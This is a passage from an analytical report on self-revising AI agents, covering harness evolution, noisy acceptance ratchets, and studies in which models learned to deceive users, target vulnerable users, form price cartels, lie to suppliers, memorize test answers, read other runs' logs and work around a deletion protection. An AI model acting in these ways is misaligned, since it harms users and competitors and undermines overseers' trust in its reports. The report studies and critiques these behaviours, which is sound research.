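At Google Discover, Wu and colleagues have one agent look for patterns in past live tests and another turn them into "skills," which are written lessons that guide the next round. A mistaken lesson can therefore shape many later proposals. *AgentX* criticizes this design on the grounds that a good result doesn't explain why something worked. In Kuaishou's own research on ranking models, a lesson needs support from at least two independent runs and must withstand the attempts of an agent whose only job is to refute it.

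Those two requirements should filter out many lessons that came from luck, but not true lessons that are bad for users. "Provocative posts get more comments" would have met both requirements at Facebook, because the effect was repeatable and the explanation was correct.

Some self-revision is much less worrying. *Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes research agents that turn their operating experience into playbooks for running experiments. Major fixes per iteration fell from 4.0 to 0.5 over 31 iterations. A crashed training job is fairly obvious, so this measure leaves less room for self-deception than a judgment of whether an idea is good.

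### Agents that rewrite another agent's instructions

Kuaishou also lets agents edit the instructions of other agents. *AgentX* calls this harness evolution, where the harness is the instructions, tools and checks around a language model. Each round can change one agent's instructions, checks, output format and rules for using tools, but not the language model or the other agents.

A round starts with a small sample of records of the agent's past work. An evaluating agent draws up a checklist from what the system's users asked for, then diagnoses where the current instructions fall short. It may find that they don't require evidence, or that they put the steps in the wrong order. Another agent turns the diagnosis into an edit to the instructions.

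The edit then faces a paired replay. A language model rewrites past requests as self-contained tasks. AgentX does the same tasks under the old instructions *h* and the new instructions *h*′, and an evaluator scores both sets of results. The system accepts the edit only if

score(*h*′) − score(*h*) > *ε*

where *ε* is a minimum improvement, and only if the edit preserves the output format, the limits on tools and the requirements for human review. Otherwise the old instructions stay, and the failed edit goes into a file for later rounds to consult.

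Kuaishou applied this to an agent that generates ideas for experiments. Over five rounds, its replay score rose from 3.76 to 4.90 out of 5. The edits added instructions to restate the goal and constraints before starting, cite evidence, explain how each idea would work, separate new ideas from duplicates, and hand over a ranked list with criteria for evaluating each idea.

These are good habits, but the score is a language model's rating of how well proposals satisfy a checklist. It doesn't measure whether the ideas improve the app, let alone whether they are good for users. Some of the edits may only have made proposals easier to grade. The system also writes new checklists and tasks each round, so the 75% and the 98% may come from tests of different difficulty. New tasks do keep the agent from gradually adapting to one fixed set. To measure the total improvement, Kuaishou could run the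 first and last versions on a set of tasks that no round had used.

A language model's opinion has some value as a guide to live results. Jiang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's overall rating of a strategy and its result in an A/B test. Ratings of technical correctness had the highest correlation, at 0.74. The correlations were lower for evidence (0.61) and completeness (0.53), which are closer to what Kuaishou's edits improved. The correlation may also weaken once a system selects for the judge's approval, as happened with the proxies in the overoptimization experiments. AgentX's production figures don't settle the matter, because over three weeks its launchable results rose from two to five a week while its concurrent experiments quadrupled from 15 to 60.

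The version for the coding agent has a firmer basis. It replays old programming tasks and compares the agent's work with the change human reviewers approved, which the agent can't see. On one complicated module, the score rose from 2.60 to 4.90 out of 5. In another case, the score fell from 3.67 to 1.80 after the evaluator misdiagnosed a failure.

*AgentX* argues that such mistakes do no lasting damage because an edit that lowers the score fails the replay, but this only guards against mistakes that lower the score. If the evaluator favors long, orderly proposals, it will recommend edits that produce them and then score the results highly, so the edits will pass the replay. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o had a similar weakness, since it counted thumbs-ups for a model trained to earn them.

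An agent whose job is to diagnose failures may also report some that never happened. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, showed language models the records of a simple board game and asked which protective checks to add to the player's harness. Every move was legal and labeled as legal. When the games had no pattern, none of 60 runs added a check for breaking a "special rule." When a few games repeated a square, 15 of 60 runs added the check and cited violations that had not occurred. One model produced 11 of the 15. The false alarms stopped when the researchers removed the prompt's assumption that there were failures to fix, or told the models the list of rules was complete.

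The score was already perfect, so the useless check could not raise it. Adding the check therefore wasn't reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The models had made a mistake, which became permanent because the loop only adds checks. A paired replay should reject most edits of this kind because they improve nothing. Even so, *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), a study of agents that improve through edits to their harness, reports four accepted edits that were meant to fix failures that had never happened. A useless edit can pass a test by chance.

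### How a lucky result becomes the baseline

At NetEase, AutoLR's agents rewrite a ranking model for a gaming-community app, train it, and receive an offline score based on clicks and watch time. Ordinary software then compares the score with that of the current code. If the gain reaches a threshold and no guardrail metric falls too far, the software marks the change KEEP and adds it to the working code. The next change builds on that code and has to beat its score, so a lucky score can change the code that all later trials start from.

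A change could earn a KEEP after a single run. A worthless change that scores well by chance therefore enters the code, is logged as progress, and becomes the starting point for further search. *AutoLR* calls this the KEEP ratchet.

NetEase's records of past thresholds are incomplete, so *AutoLR* uses a common floor of 0.001 in its analysis. That is slightly less than the range covered by the middle half of all measured changes, which was 0.00126 in the main feed and 0.00120 in the video feed. The software kept 3.82% of changes in the main feed and 5.03% in the video feed, or about 70 of 1,586 in total. It had an optional check that would raise the threshold if repeated runs were noisy, but the check was switched off.

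This spread combines chance with real differences between changes, so it doesn't measure the noise in a single run. If no change had any effect and the whole spread were normally distributed noise, roughly 13% to 14% of results would have cleared the floor. The actual shares were lower, at 4.7% in the main feed and 8.5% in the video feed, probably because most changes made the model slightly worse. Many of the changes that cleared the floor could still have done so by chance.

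An agent's log can show a large improvement when nothing has improved. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes, none of which has any real effect. It measures the baseline afresh for each change and accepts the change if it measures at least *σ* better, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise in a measured difference. Chance alone produces a result that good 15.9% of the time, so the agent accepts about 16 changes. Their measured gains average 1.53*σ*, so the log shows a total improvement of about 24*σ*.

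| 100 changes tried | Accepted | Gain in the log | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real effect, fresh baseline each time | 16 | 24*σ* | 0 |
| Each is worse by 0.5*σ*, fresh baseline each time | 7 | 9.6*σ* | −3.3*σ* |
| No real effect, baseline keeps its old score | About 1 | Less than 2*σ* | 0 |

In the second row, the model gets worse while the log records seven improvements in a row. Hu and Tang (2026) prove this more generally in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. If every proposal is equally harmful and each comparison uses fresh test questions, performance drifts downward even though every accepted change shows a gain.

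In the third row, the loop stores the winner's score and never measures it again (the row assumes that every score is equally noisy). A later change has to beat a score inflated by luck, so few are accepted. The log is less inflated, but the loop will also reject real improvements. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* calls this "ratchet slippage." In one of its experiments, three accepted versions first scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323, but scored 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again. The study's remedy is to remeasure each accepted version before judging the next. *AutoLR* describes the accepted measurement as the reference for later experiments, so NetEase's case may be closer to the third row than the first.

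A fresh baseline doesn't stop the agent from adopting lucky changes, but it makes them easy to detect. In the first row, the hundredth baseline measurement would be no higher than the first, apart from noise. Someone who compared the baselines instead of adding up the gains would see that nothing had improved.

#### How large the effect can be

*AutoLR* shows that this mechanism exists but can't estimate its size, because NetEase didn't repeat enough runs. Hu and Tang measured it in a small example of a full merger, in which language models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model saw its current instructions and four of its failures, then wrote four new versions of the instructions. The best one replaced the current version if it scored higher on a set of test questions. Hu and Tang measured the real accuracy on a separate set of 600 questions.

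After the first rewrite, most new versions were worse than the one they were meant to replace. The loop's final score exceeded its real accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. When the task was classifying questions, the loops made real gains of 14 points or more. But when the task was sorting bank customers' queries, the loops with 16 test questions recorded a gain of 12.5 points while real accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a drop small enough to be chance.

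The optimizer's curse explains the inflated scores, and one response is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. *AutoLR* recommends a confirming run before every KEEP. But Hu and Tang found that a standard significance test gave up 7 to 12 points of real improvement on the question task, because it also rejected good changes. Choosing a winner on half of the test questions and confirming it on the other half did no better than accepting whatever scored highest. *AutoLR*'s proposal uses a new run instead of splitting an old one, but it could also reject some real gains.

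It is easier to get an accurate report of progress. Hu and Tang scored the first and current instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, at about a tenth of the cost of the loop's own tests. The remaining error is still as large as many of the gains, so a firm with a mature product would need a bigger test.

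At NetEase, the ratchet could waste months of computing and steer the search in a poor direction, but it couldn't release a change to users by itself because people still controlled live tests and full rollout. Nine rollout reviews recorded gains with users, so some of AutoLR's work was probably useful. But the records don't link those launches to particular offline results, so they can't show how many of the roughly 70 changes were accepted by luck.

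### Noise and proxy pursuit

The KEEP ratchet and proxy pursuit can both produce a log that shows a long series of gains when nothing has really improved. But the ratchet can do this even if the agent isn't pursuing a high score and the metric is good. A loop that relied on single noisy measurements of users' actual well-being would also record false gains.

Repeating the measurement on new data separates the two problems, as it does for the optimizer's curse. If the gain persists, the firm still has to find out whether users are better off and whether the agent chose the change because it raised the score. If the improvements an agent reports vanish in live use, the firm should therefore check for noise before it suspects the agent of gaming the metric.

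An agent could also exploit noise on purpose by running an evaluation ten times and reporting only the best result. That would be proxy pursuit, and a firm could look for it in the logs of unreported runs. AutoLR's agents have little opportunity to do this, because ordinary software runs the evaluations, reads the scores and applies the rule. The risk is greater where the agent decides how often to measure and which result to record.

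## Experiments on agents that adapt to audience and customer response

Firms that deploy self-revising agents publish changes in their metrics but very little about the effects on users. Researchers can measure both in controlled experiments. They mostly use simulated people, often a second language model playing a customer or a voter, because testing manipulation on real people would be expensive and sometimes unethical.

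### An outer loop that rewards changing the users

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that their clicks become easier to predict. Ordinary training rarely leads to the second, because each update is based only on the current error. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether this remains true when another process selects among several learners.

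The process they added, population-based training, trains several learners in parallel. Every so often, a program ranks them by performance and overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This is much like A/B testing. The program scores the learners after they have had time to affect their users, then copies the best performers however they earned their scores, even if they did it by making their users more predictable. Similarly, Meta's agent that retunes a live recommender every three days works with users whom its earlier settings have already influenced.

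Krueger and colleagues isolated the effect in a small game. In each round, a learner either cooperates or defects. Defecting gains an extra half point in that round but loses a full point in the next. They programmed the learners to maximize only their current-round score, so the learners should defect, and without the outer loop they did. With the outer loop and a large population, they often cooperated, even though the rewards were unchanged and no learner could look ahead. This happened even when the outer loop made its selection after every round, probably because a learner that cooperates in one round usually cooperated in the round before and so avoids the one-point loss.

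They then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article to one type of user made that type more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The program selected among 20 learners for accuracy. These learners became accurate sooner than learners trained without selection, but their users' interests also changed faster and further.

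The researchers had built drift into the simulation, so users drifted in both conditions, and the finding is the extra drift. Among learners of equal accuracy, selection increased drift only when accuracy was above 60%, and reduced it below that. A trial with a weak recommender could therefore be falsely reassuring. The learners were tiny networks that couldn't have had a plan for their users. The result is clean support for the gaming claim but has no bearing on the aim claim.

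As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the learners among copies of the environment so that none of them benefited from changes it had made. This nearly eliminated the problem in the game but had no noticeable effect on drift in the news simulation. A firm could similarly move users between variants during a trial, but slow harms would then be harder to detect.

### Rewriting posts for engagement

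A language model can change its behavior between rounds without retraining because it can read its previous attempts. In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a topic and asked for a tweet, then repeatedly returned each model's last tweet and asked for a more engaging version. GPT-3.5 judged engagement, which was the proxy, and Google's Perspective API scored toxicity, which was the harm. A run counted as getting worse if toxicity tended to rise from one version to the next.

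They also tested agents on everyday tasks with simulated software tools, and had GPT-4 judge whether each agent did something unsafe. The table gives both results, with and without their countermeasure, LCO.

| Model | Toxicity rose, unmodified | Toxicity rose, with LCO | Unsafe tool use, unmodified | Unsafe tool use, with LCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 46.2% | 31.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 36.7% | 22.2% | 7.0% |
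| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 42.9% | 21.5% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0% | 52.6% | 33.1% | 6.3% |

The toxicity figures are less dramatic than they look, because toxicity would rise in about half of the runs even if it moved at random. The 54.5% for GPT-3.5 is therefore close to no effect, although its average trend was statistically significant. The results for GPT-4 and Llama are too far above 50% to dismiss as random movement. The measure also ignores the size of the change, so a post that went from very polite to fairly polite would count as a rise in toxicity.

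No audience chose between posts in this experiment. In another version, Wan and colleagues had four copies of a model write tweets. GPT-3.5 picked the most engaging one, and all four copies started the next round from it. Toxicity rose in 68.9% of GPT-4's runs and 50% of GPT-3.5's, which is no worse than without the competition. So the toxicity probably came from the models' own criteria for an engaging post. The firms, by contrast, had to show people the variants to find out which would win.

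One of the tool tasks is closer to proxy pursuit. An agent had to delete every task with "Test" in its title, but one of these, about preparing for an English test, was protected. After a single refusal, the agent tried to get around the protection by changing the task's status. No trials had rewarded this workaround.

In LCO, the model first lists a few safety constraints for the task. It then writes several candidates, combines the better ones, rewrites the worse ones, and has GPT-4o choose the one that best balances safety and effectiveness. Engagement continued to rise under LCO. However, the search ranks candidate tweets with the same toxicity tool that measures the outcome, so some of the improvement comes from choosing tweets that score well on that tool. The constraint list doesn't use the tool, so its result is more convincing. On its own, the list brought GPT-4 down to 41.7%. For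 unsafe tool use, the paper gives two figures for GPT-4 with LCO, 7.0% and 0.7%, so the exact size of that improvement is unclear.

GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, GPT-4 from 2023, and the other two models from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often current models would do the same. Newer models may not do better, though, since GPT-3.5 was the weakest of the four and had the smallest rise in toxicity.

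### Training on what people like

Two earlier studies went further and trained models on an audience's reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal OpenAI used in its sycophantic update five months later. Other language models simulated the users. Each round of training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and initially behaved well in most of the settings.

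Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. When users tempted by things such as drugs or violence gave good ratings for encouragement, the model learned to encourage them. When a flight booking failed and users disliked hearing about errors, it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions, and to leave out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful. Williams and colleagues concede that this last setting was unrealistic, because the simulated users enjoyed the harmful choice and then rated the model more highly.

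It is also unrealistic to assume that all users reward bad advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy conversations with only 2% of users doing so. The model learned to recognize those users from their background and gave bad advice only to them. Unlike GPT-4o's flattery, this harm would be invisible to most users.

An A/B test could easily miss this harm too. Suppose a firm surveys 10,000 users in each group about their well-being, on a scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the new model lowers the scores of the vulnerable 2% of users by 20 points each. The average falls by only 0.4 points, and the standard error of the difference is 0.28, so the result could easily be chance. But if the firm knows which users are vulnerable and compares only those 200 in each group, the difference is 20 points with a standard error of 2, and the harm is obvious.

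Some obvious safeguards made things worse. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but started to talk users out of traveling. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests often failed to detect the manipulation even without the added safety training.

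When asked to reason before answering, the trained models almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's own good. Williams and colleagues think this is more like motivated reasoning, in which training changes the behavior and the justification follows, than a paternalistic plan. If they are right, an agent's written reasons are weak evidence for the aim claim, whether they sound sinister or kind. They also tried training over as many as ten steps of conversation, but training was unstable and the harm didn't increase, so the study gives little support to the argument that longer horizons make gaming worse.

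#### Sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, applied much lighter selection. For each of 1,024 products, a small model wrote two sales pitches, and 20 simulated customers each picked one. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the pitches that most customers preferred. They did the same with candidates' campaign speeches and social media posts about news articles. In one version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o-mini played the audience of 20 characters, some from films, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

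After this version of the training, the models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions. GPT-4o then checked the texts for harm.

| Harm | Qwen3-8B, before and after | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Elections: figures not in the source | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
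| Social media: figures not in the source | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

El and Zou's summary reports these changes in relative terms, which makes them sound larger. The most alarming figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is a change from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts. That is too large to be chance, but the same measure fell for Llama. Qwen's change in sales, from about nine pitches in 1,024 to 13, could easily be chance. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but they come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deception by 5.7%, which is within the measurement's noise.

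When El and Zou replaced the characters with simple demographic profiles, populist language and misrepresentation still rose on average, but invented figures in campaign speeches did not, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. So some of the harms depend on who is in the audience, as one would expect if the model is learning what that audience likes.

This study also included a test on real people, in which 38 participants compared product descriptions. They preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to its result with simulated customers. The gain in persuasiveness therefore seems to carry over to people, at least for sales. The checker found no misrepresentation in more than 97% of the trained model's pitches, so most of the gain probably came from livelier writing. A seller who removed the deceptive pitches might lose very little of that gain.

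#### Later follow-ups

More recent work extends these results to agents that compete with each other. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), rewarding Qwen3-8B for better deals during reinforcement learning made it bargain deceptively under several training configurations. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents under one payment scheme came to use fewer words and give less accurate answers. Nobody had told them how payment worked or given them any feedback, so they couldn't have been aiming for the money. The changes came from selection alone, as in the bottle-cap example.

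*Evolving Deception* (2026) is closer to a full merger. Its agents bid for contracts, reflect on the results and rewrite their own instructions. Without being prompted to deceive, they drifted toward misrepresenting their abilities, which won them more contracts, and developed rationalizations for doing so. This is some evidence for the aim claim, because the agents propose the changes to their own instructions and can see what the changes are for. However, the simulation doesn't fully capture long-term reputation, which is a real contractor's main reason not to lie.

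### Agents that run a business

The longest experiments of this kind put an agent in charge of a shop. *Vending-Bench* (2025) tested whether a model could stay coherent while running a simulated vending machine for a long time. In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs the machine for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 over five runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182. Other business simulations also score agents mainly on the money they make, according to *AutoVend* (2026).

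Andon Labs also examines how the agents earned their money. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three earlier Claude models formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds, and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Claude Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often, but it made less money. The lower earnings may not be due to its greater honesty, because Opus 4.8 also used far more reasoning and so had to condense its memory more often, which may have hurt its results.

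In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the next model, Claude Fable 5, returned to some of the earlier tactics. It lied to a supplier, claiming that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In other simulated businesses, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12, according to NeuronFeed's summary. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

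Claude Opus 5 then competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refunds. TechFeed, citing TechCrunch, reports 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. The number of broken agreements is an odd measure of harm, because customers are better off when a price-fixing deal fails. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes one such case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

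#### Following instructions or pursuing a proxy

These agents mostly do what they were asked to do. Raising the price of a popular drink or bargaining hard with a wholesaler is ordinary profit seeking. Proxy pursuit requires a goal that the proxy stands for, and such a goal is hard to identify in the simulation. The score is the bank balance, and there is no owner who could face legal trouble.

A real owner would want lawful profit and customers who come back. By that standard, lying to suppliers and fixing prices raise the proxy at the expense of the goal, and there is some evidence that Fable 5 knew this. NeuronFeed quotes it as calling price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before it fixed prices anyway and called it market stabilization. The model foresaw that the tactic would be profitable, so no selection loop was needed to discover it. This result is the closest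 in this section to what the aim claim predicts.

The agent's behavior still has two innocent explanations. The agent may have taken its instructions to mean that only money counted, or it may have behaved worse because it knew that nobody would be hurt. Anthropic's own audit found that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models, TechFeed reports, so the setting seems to matter a great deal. Andon Labs could test the first explanation by adding one sentence to the prompt, saying that the owner wants to deal honestly and obey the law, and rerunning the same simulated year. If the cartels disappeared, the agents had mostly been following instructions, whereas cartels that continued would be much better evidence of proxy pursuit.

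#### Real shops

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to "generate profits." It failed to do so because it made mistakes and offered discounts that customers could exploit, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026). A second phase went better, but the model, instructions, tools and roles had all changed at once, so it is unclear which changes helped.

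Futurism reports that a vending agent with $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters, who were its customers, gamed the agent by talking it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, describes a café in Stockholm run by an agent told to be profitable and friendly. In its first weeks, the café took in $5,700 and spent over $16,000, some of it on 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs blames the agent's limited memory.

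These agents failed to raise their metric, so their behavior doesn't show what a more competent agent would do to raise it. The newsroom and office agents were also much older than the models that formed cartels in simulation. The worst conduct in the simulations was mostly toward suppliers and competitors, which were software. We don't yet know whether a current model would cheat real customers over a year of real trading.

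### Simulated audiences and stated goals

A simulated customer chooses a product but never receives it, so it can't discover that the phone case isn't silicone and ask for a refund. Simulations like this probably make deception look more profitable than it is, and El and Zou suggest that real users might punish invented claims. But users can only punish deception they discover. Someone whose flight was never booked will find out by the time they get to the airport, while someone whom a chatbot encouraged to drink may never blame the chatbot. The studies are therefore a better guide to harms that users don't notice or don't mind, which were also the ones that Facebook and OpenAI had trouble detecting.

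These experiments differ more in their prompts than in their audiences. Wan and colleagues' unmodified agents and the vending agents had a target and little or no guidance about its limits, so any that gamed the target may not have known what else their users cared about. Wan and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction to put safety first. Unsafe tool use fell for all four models, from 33.1% to 14.6% for Llama but only from 21.5% to 17.4% for Qwen, and helpfulness ratings didn't fall. In the tweet experiment, the same instruction cut the share of runs with rising toxicity from 68.8% to 35% for Qwen, but only from 76% to 70% for GPT-4. GPT-4 did much better with its own list of specific constraints, so a general appeal to safety may be too vague for some models to apply.

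Facebook's ranking models couldn't follow instructions, so to the extent that agents act on a stated goal, they are less dangerous than the earlier cases suggest.

However, training can work against such a statement. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, the candidate's biography or the facts, but several harms still increased. The training rewarded whatever the audience chose, whether or not it was faithful. Every model had the instruction, so the study can't show how much worse the results would have been without it.

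A firm's selection loop could have the same effect if it keeps the proposals that raise the metric and stores them as examples for the next round. YouTube would be a good place to test this because its agent works from both a prompt and a journal. Its engineers could add a description of what users should get from the site to the prompt, then compare the proposals with and without it, first with an empty journal and then with a full one. If the description changed the proposals only when the journal was empty, past results would be overriding the stated goal.

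## Experiments on agents that run their own research or rewrite their own code

Research tasks don't need the simulated audiences that make persuasion experiments hard to interpret. The agent designs each trial and writes the code, a program scores it, and the agent uses the score to decide what to keep. Researchers can then check the result on data that the agent never saw.

A score can rise without real progress for several reasons. One is honest overfitting, in which the agent keeps changes that happen to suit its test examples, or that scored well by luck, and mistakes them for real improvements. The KEEP ratchet at NetEase works this way. Human teams overfit too, so overfitting is not evidence about an agent's aims.

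An agent can also exploit a weak measure, for example by memorizing the answers to a test that never changes. GPT-4o's flattery similarly drew thumbs-ups from users, although the model may not have been aiming for them. If an agent uses a tactic it knows is useless for the task, that is some evidence that it is aiming for a high score.

Finally, an agent can change the measure by editing the scoring code, the data that the code reads, or the definition of success. The models at OpenAI and Facebook had no way to do this, so the firms' record is a poor guide to this behavior.

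### Memorized verses

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, gave two commercial coding agents a problem from their own app, which helps people memorize the Quran. Given an error-filled transcript of a recitation, the software has to identify the verses recited, divide the transcript between them, and reject recordings of anything else. The score is the sum of the error rates on these three tasks, so lower is better, and a program that rejects every recording scores 2.

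The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each had three runs of up to 30 experiments or one hour. In each experiment the agent tried one idea, ran the scoring program, and kept the change if the score improved. The agent couldn't edit the scoring program. But in the first study, the program scored the agent on the same 258 recordings the agent was working with, and printed the correct verses whenever the agent got them wrong.

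All six runs arrived at much the same algorithm and then diverged. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, when its score had leveled off, and refused to write special rules for single recordings. Codex ran 16 to 30 experiments and fixed many of the remaining errors one at a time. One of its programs matched a particular garbled transcript directly to the right verse. This clearly exploits a weak measure, but it does little to support the aim claim, because the instructions asked for a lower score and didn't forbid memorizing, and the two agents guessed differently about what the developers wanted.

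In a second study, the researchers held back 107 of the recordings and told both agents they had done so. They also stopped printing the right answers and gave each run its own isolated copy of the files. Codex's new programs contained no memorized verses. The table shows the average scores.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study: score | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| First study: verse numbers written into each program | 0 | 19 to 41 |
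| Second study: score on the agent's own recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study: score on held-out recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Second study: held-out score, leaving out the rejection job | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Claude Code's apparent large lead on the held-out recordings comes from a single recording. Only two of the held-out recordings weren't recitation, and one Codex program accepted one of them, which added 0.5 to its score. Codex did better on average on the other two jobs, but that is also uncertain, because there were only three runs each and their best runs were almost equal, at 0.079 for Codex and 0.080 for Claude Code.

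Askarbekuly and colleagues predicted that Codex would lose far more than Claude Code when it moved to new recordings, and they count the prediction as confirmed because Codex's average loss was 4.5 times Claude Code's. Without the rejection job, however, the losses barely differed (0.065 and 0.052). Codex's extra optimization in this study was mostly wasted effort and did little harm, whereas the tactics that raised the metrics at Facebook and OpenAI were bad for users.

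It is less clear how much harm the memorizing did, because the programs from the first study had already used every recording and there was no new data to test them on. The second study also can't show what stopped the memorizing, because the researchers made four changes at once. Withholding the answers may have been enough by itself.

Even with the scoring program locked, information could still pass between runs. In an early attempt at the second study, Codex found the first study's logs and read a Claude Code run's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database. Claude Code twice saved advice for "future runs on this repo" in its long-term memory. Nobody had told the agents not to do these things. The researchers discarded the contaminated runs, including one in which the agent could have accessed the held-out recordings, and started again with isolated copies.

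More encouragingly, both agents noticed that one recording had the wrong label and declined to fit their programs to it, even though doing so could have improved their scores. A person later confirmed the error. The possible gain was tiny, but this is an example of agents following their understanding of a task rather than the metric.

The best Codex program now runs in the app. It scored 0.079 on the held-out recordings, compared with 0.760 for the software people had built over several months. Askarbekuly and colleagues call this a tenfold improvement, but 0.5 of the old software's 0.760 again came from a single recording. On the other two jobs the improvement was about threefold, which is still impressive for an hour's work.

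### An agent that writes the test

In most of the systems that firms have deployed, people set the metric. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, studied what happens when an agent helps set it. They asked Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, to build a benchmark for AI research agents, with ten tasks and criteria for grading them. Muse Spark then revised the benchmark over ten rounds. In each round, it and a smaller model attempted the tasks. Low scores counted in the benchmark's favor, because a test that every model passes can't show which models are better.

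If the agent were judged only by how badly these solvers did, it would do best by writing impossible tasks. Suppose the solvers average 60 points on each of ten fair tasks. If the agent replaces three of them with tasks that nobody can solve, the average falls to 42 and the benchmark looks much harder. A missing file, a contradictory requirement or a grader that rejects correct answers would each make a task impossible. Impossible tasks score zero, and no fair task can score lower, so a loop that selects only for failure will tend to fill the benchmark with broken tasks, even if the agent breaks them only by accident.

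Li and colleagues therefore added two checks. The agent had to supply its own solution to every task, and that solution had to score at least 0.9 out of 1. This rules out many impossible tasks, but a high score could still depend on some detail that only whoever wrote the task would know. So a language model also judged whether each version was valid, correct, feasible and useful, and later rounds could build only on versions that passed.

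In one run, the fifth version had the lowest score so far, 47.4, but the judge in the second check found that it wasn't feasible. The agent went back to the third version and, in the eighth round, reached 43.5 with a benchmark that passed every check. The judge also caught the opposite problem, a version that was too easy because its supposedly neutral files gave away the answers.

For an independent measurement, the researchers gave the finished benchmarks to Claude Opus 5, which had played no part in the loop. It scored 98.0 on the benchmark that the agent had built on its own. For two others, a person had written a detailed specification and chosen the source material. Claude Opus 5 scored 65.9 on the first, which tests whether a model can judge if authors' replies to reviewers resolve the criticisms, and 84.4 on the second, which tests whether an agent can avoid proposing research ideas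 that have already failed. When the person gave only a sentence of direction, the scores were 83.1 and 90.7.

The autonomous agent tried to make a hard test but produced one that a strong model could nearly ace, so it didn't game its metric. This is only slightly reassuring about what an agent would do without checks, because it was a single run and the checks in place would have blocked the easiest ways to cheat. The result does suggest that people still contribute something by deciding what to measure. A person also helped partway through another run, which had stalled, by giving three instructions. Muse Spark's score on the benchmark then fell to 64.2, compared with 88.1 in a copy of the run that continued without help.

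The independent measurement with a new solver can show that the agent has written tasks to defeat two particular models, but it can't show that a task is impossible, because the new solver will fail that task too. Muse Spark was also the judge, so it could have missed the same flaws when judging a task as when writing it. A better test of whether the tasks are fair would be to have human experts attempt a sample of them.

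### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with trials. Its coding agent studies records of its failures, proposes and makes a change to its own code, and then attempts a set of programming tasks. Versions that still work go into an archive, and those with higher scores are more likely to produce the next version. The agent's tools and procedures change, but its language model stays the same. This is nearly a full merger, except that the agent can't edit the rule for choosing which versions to build on.

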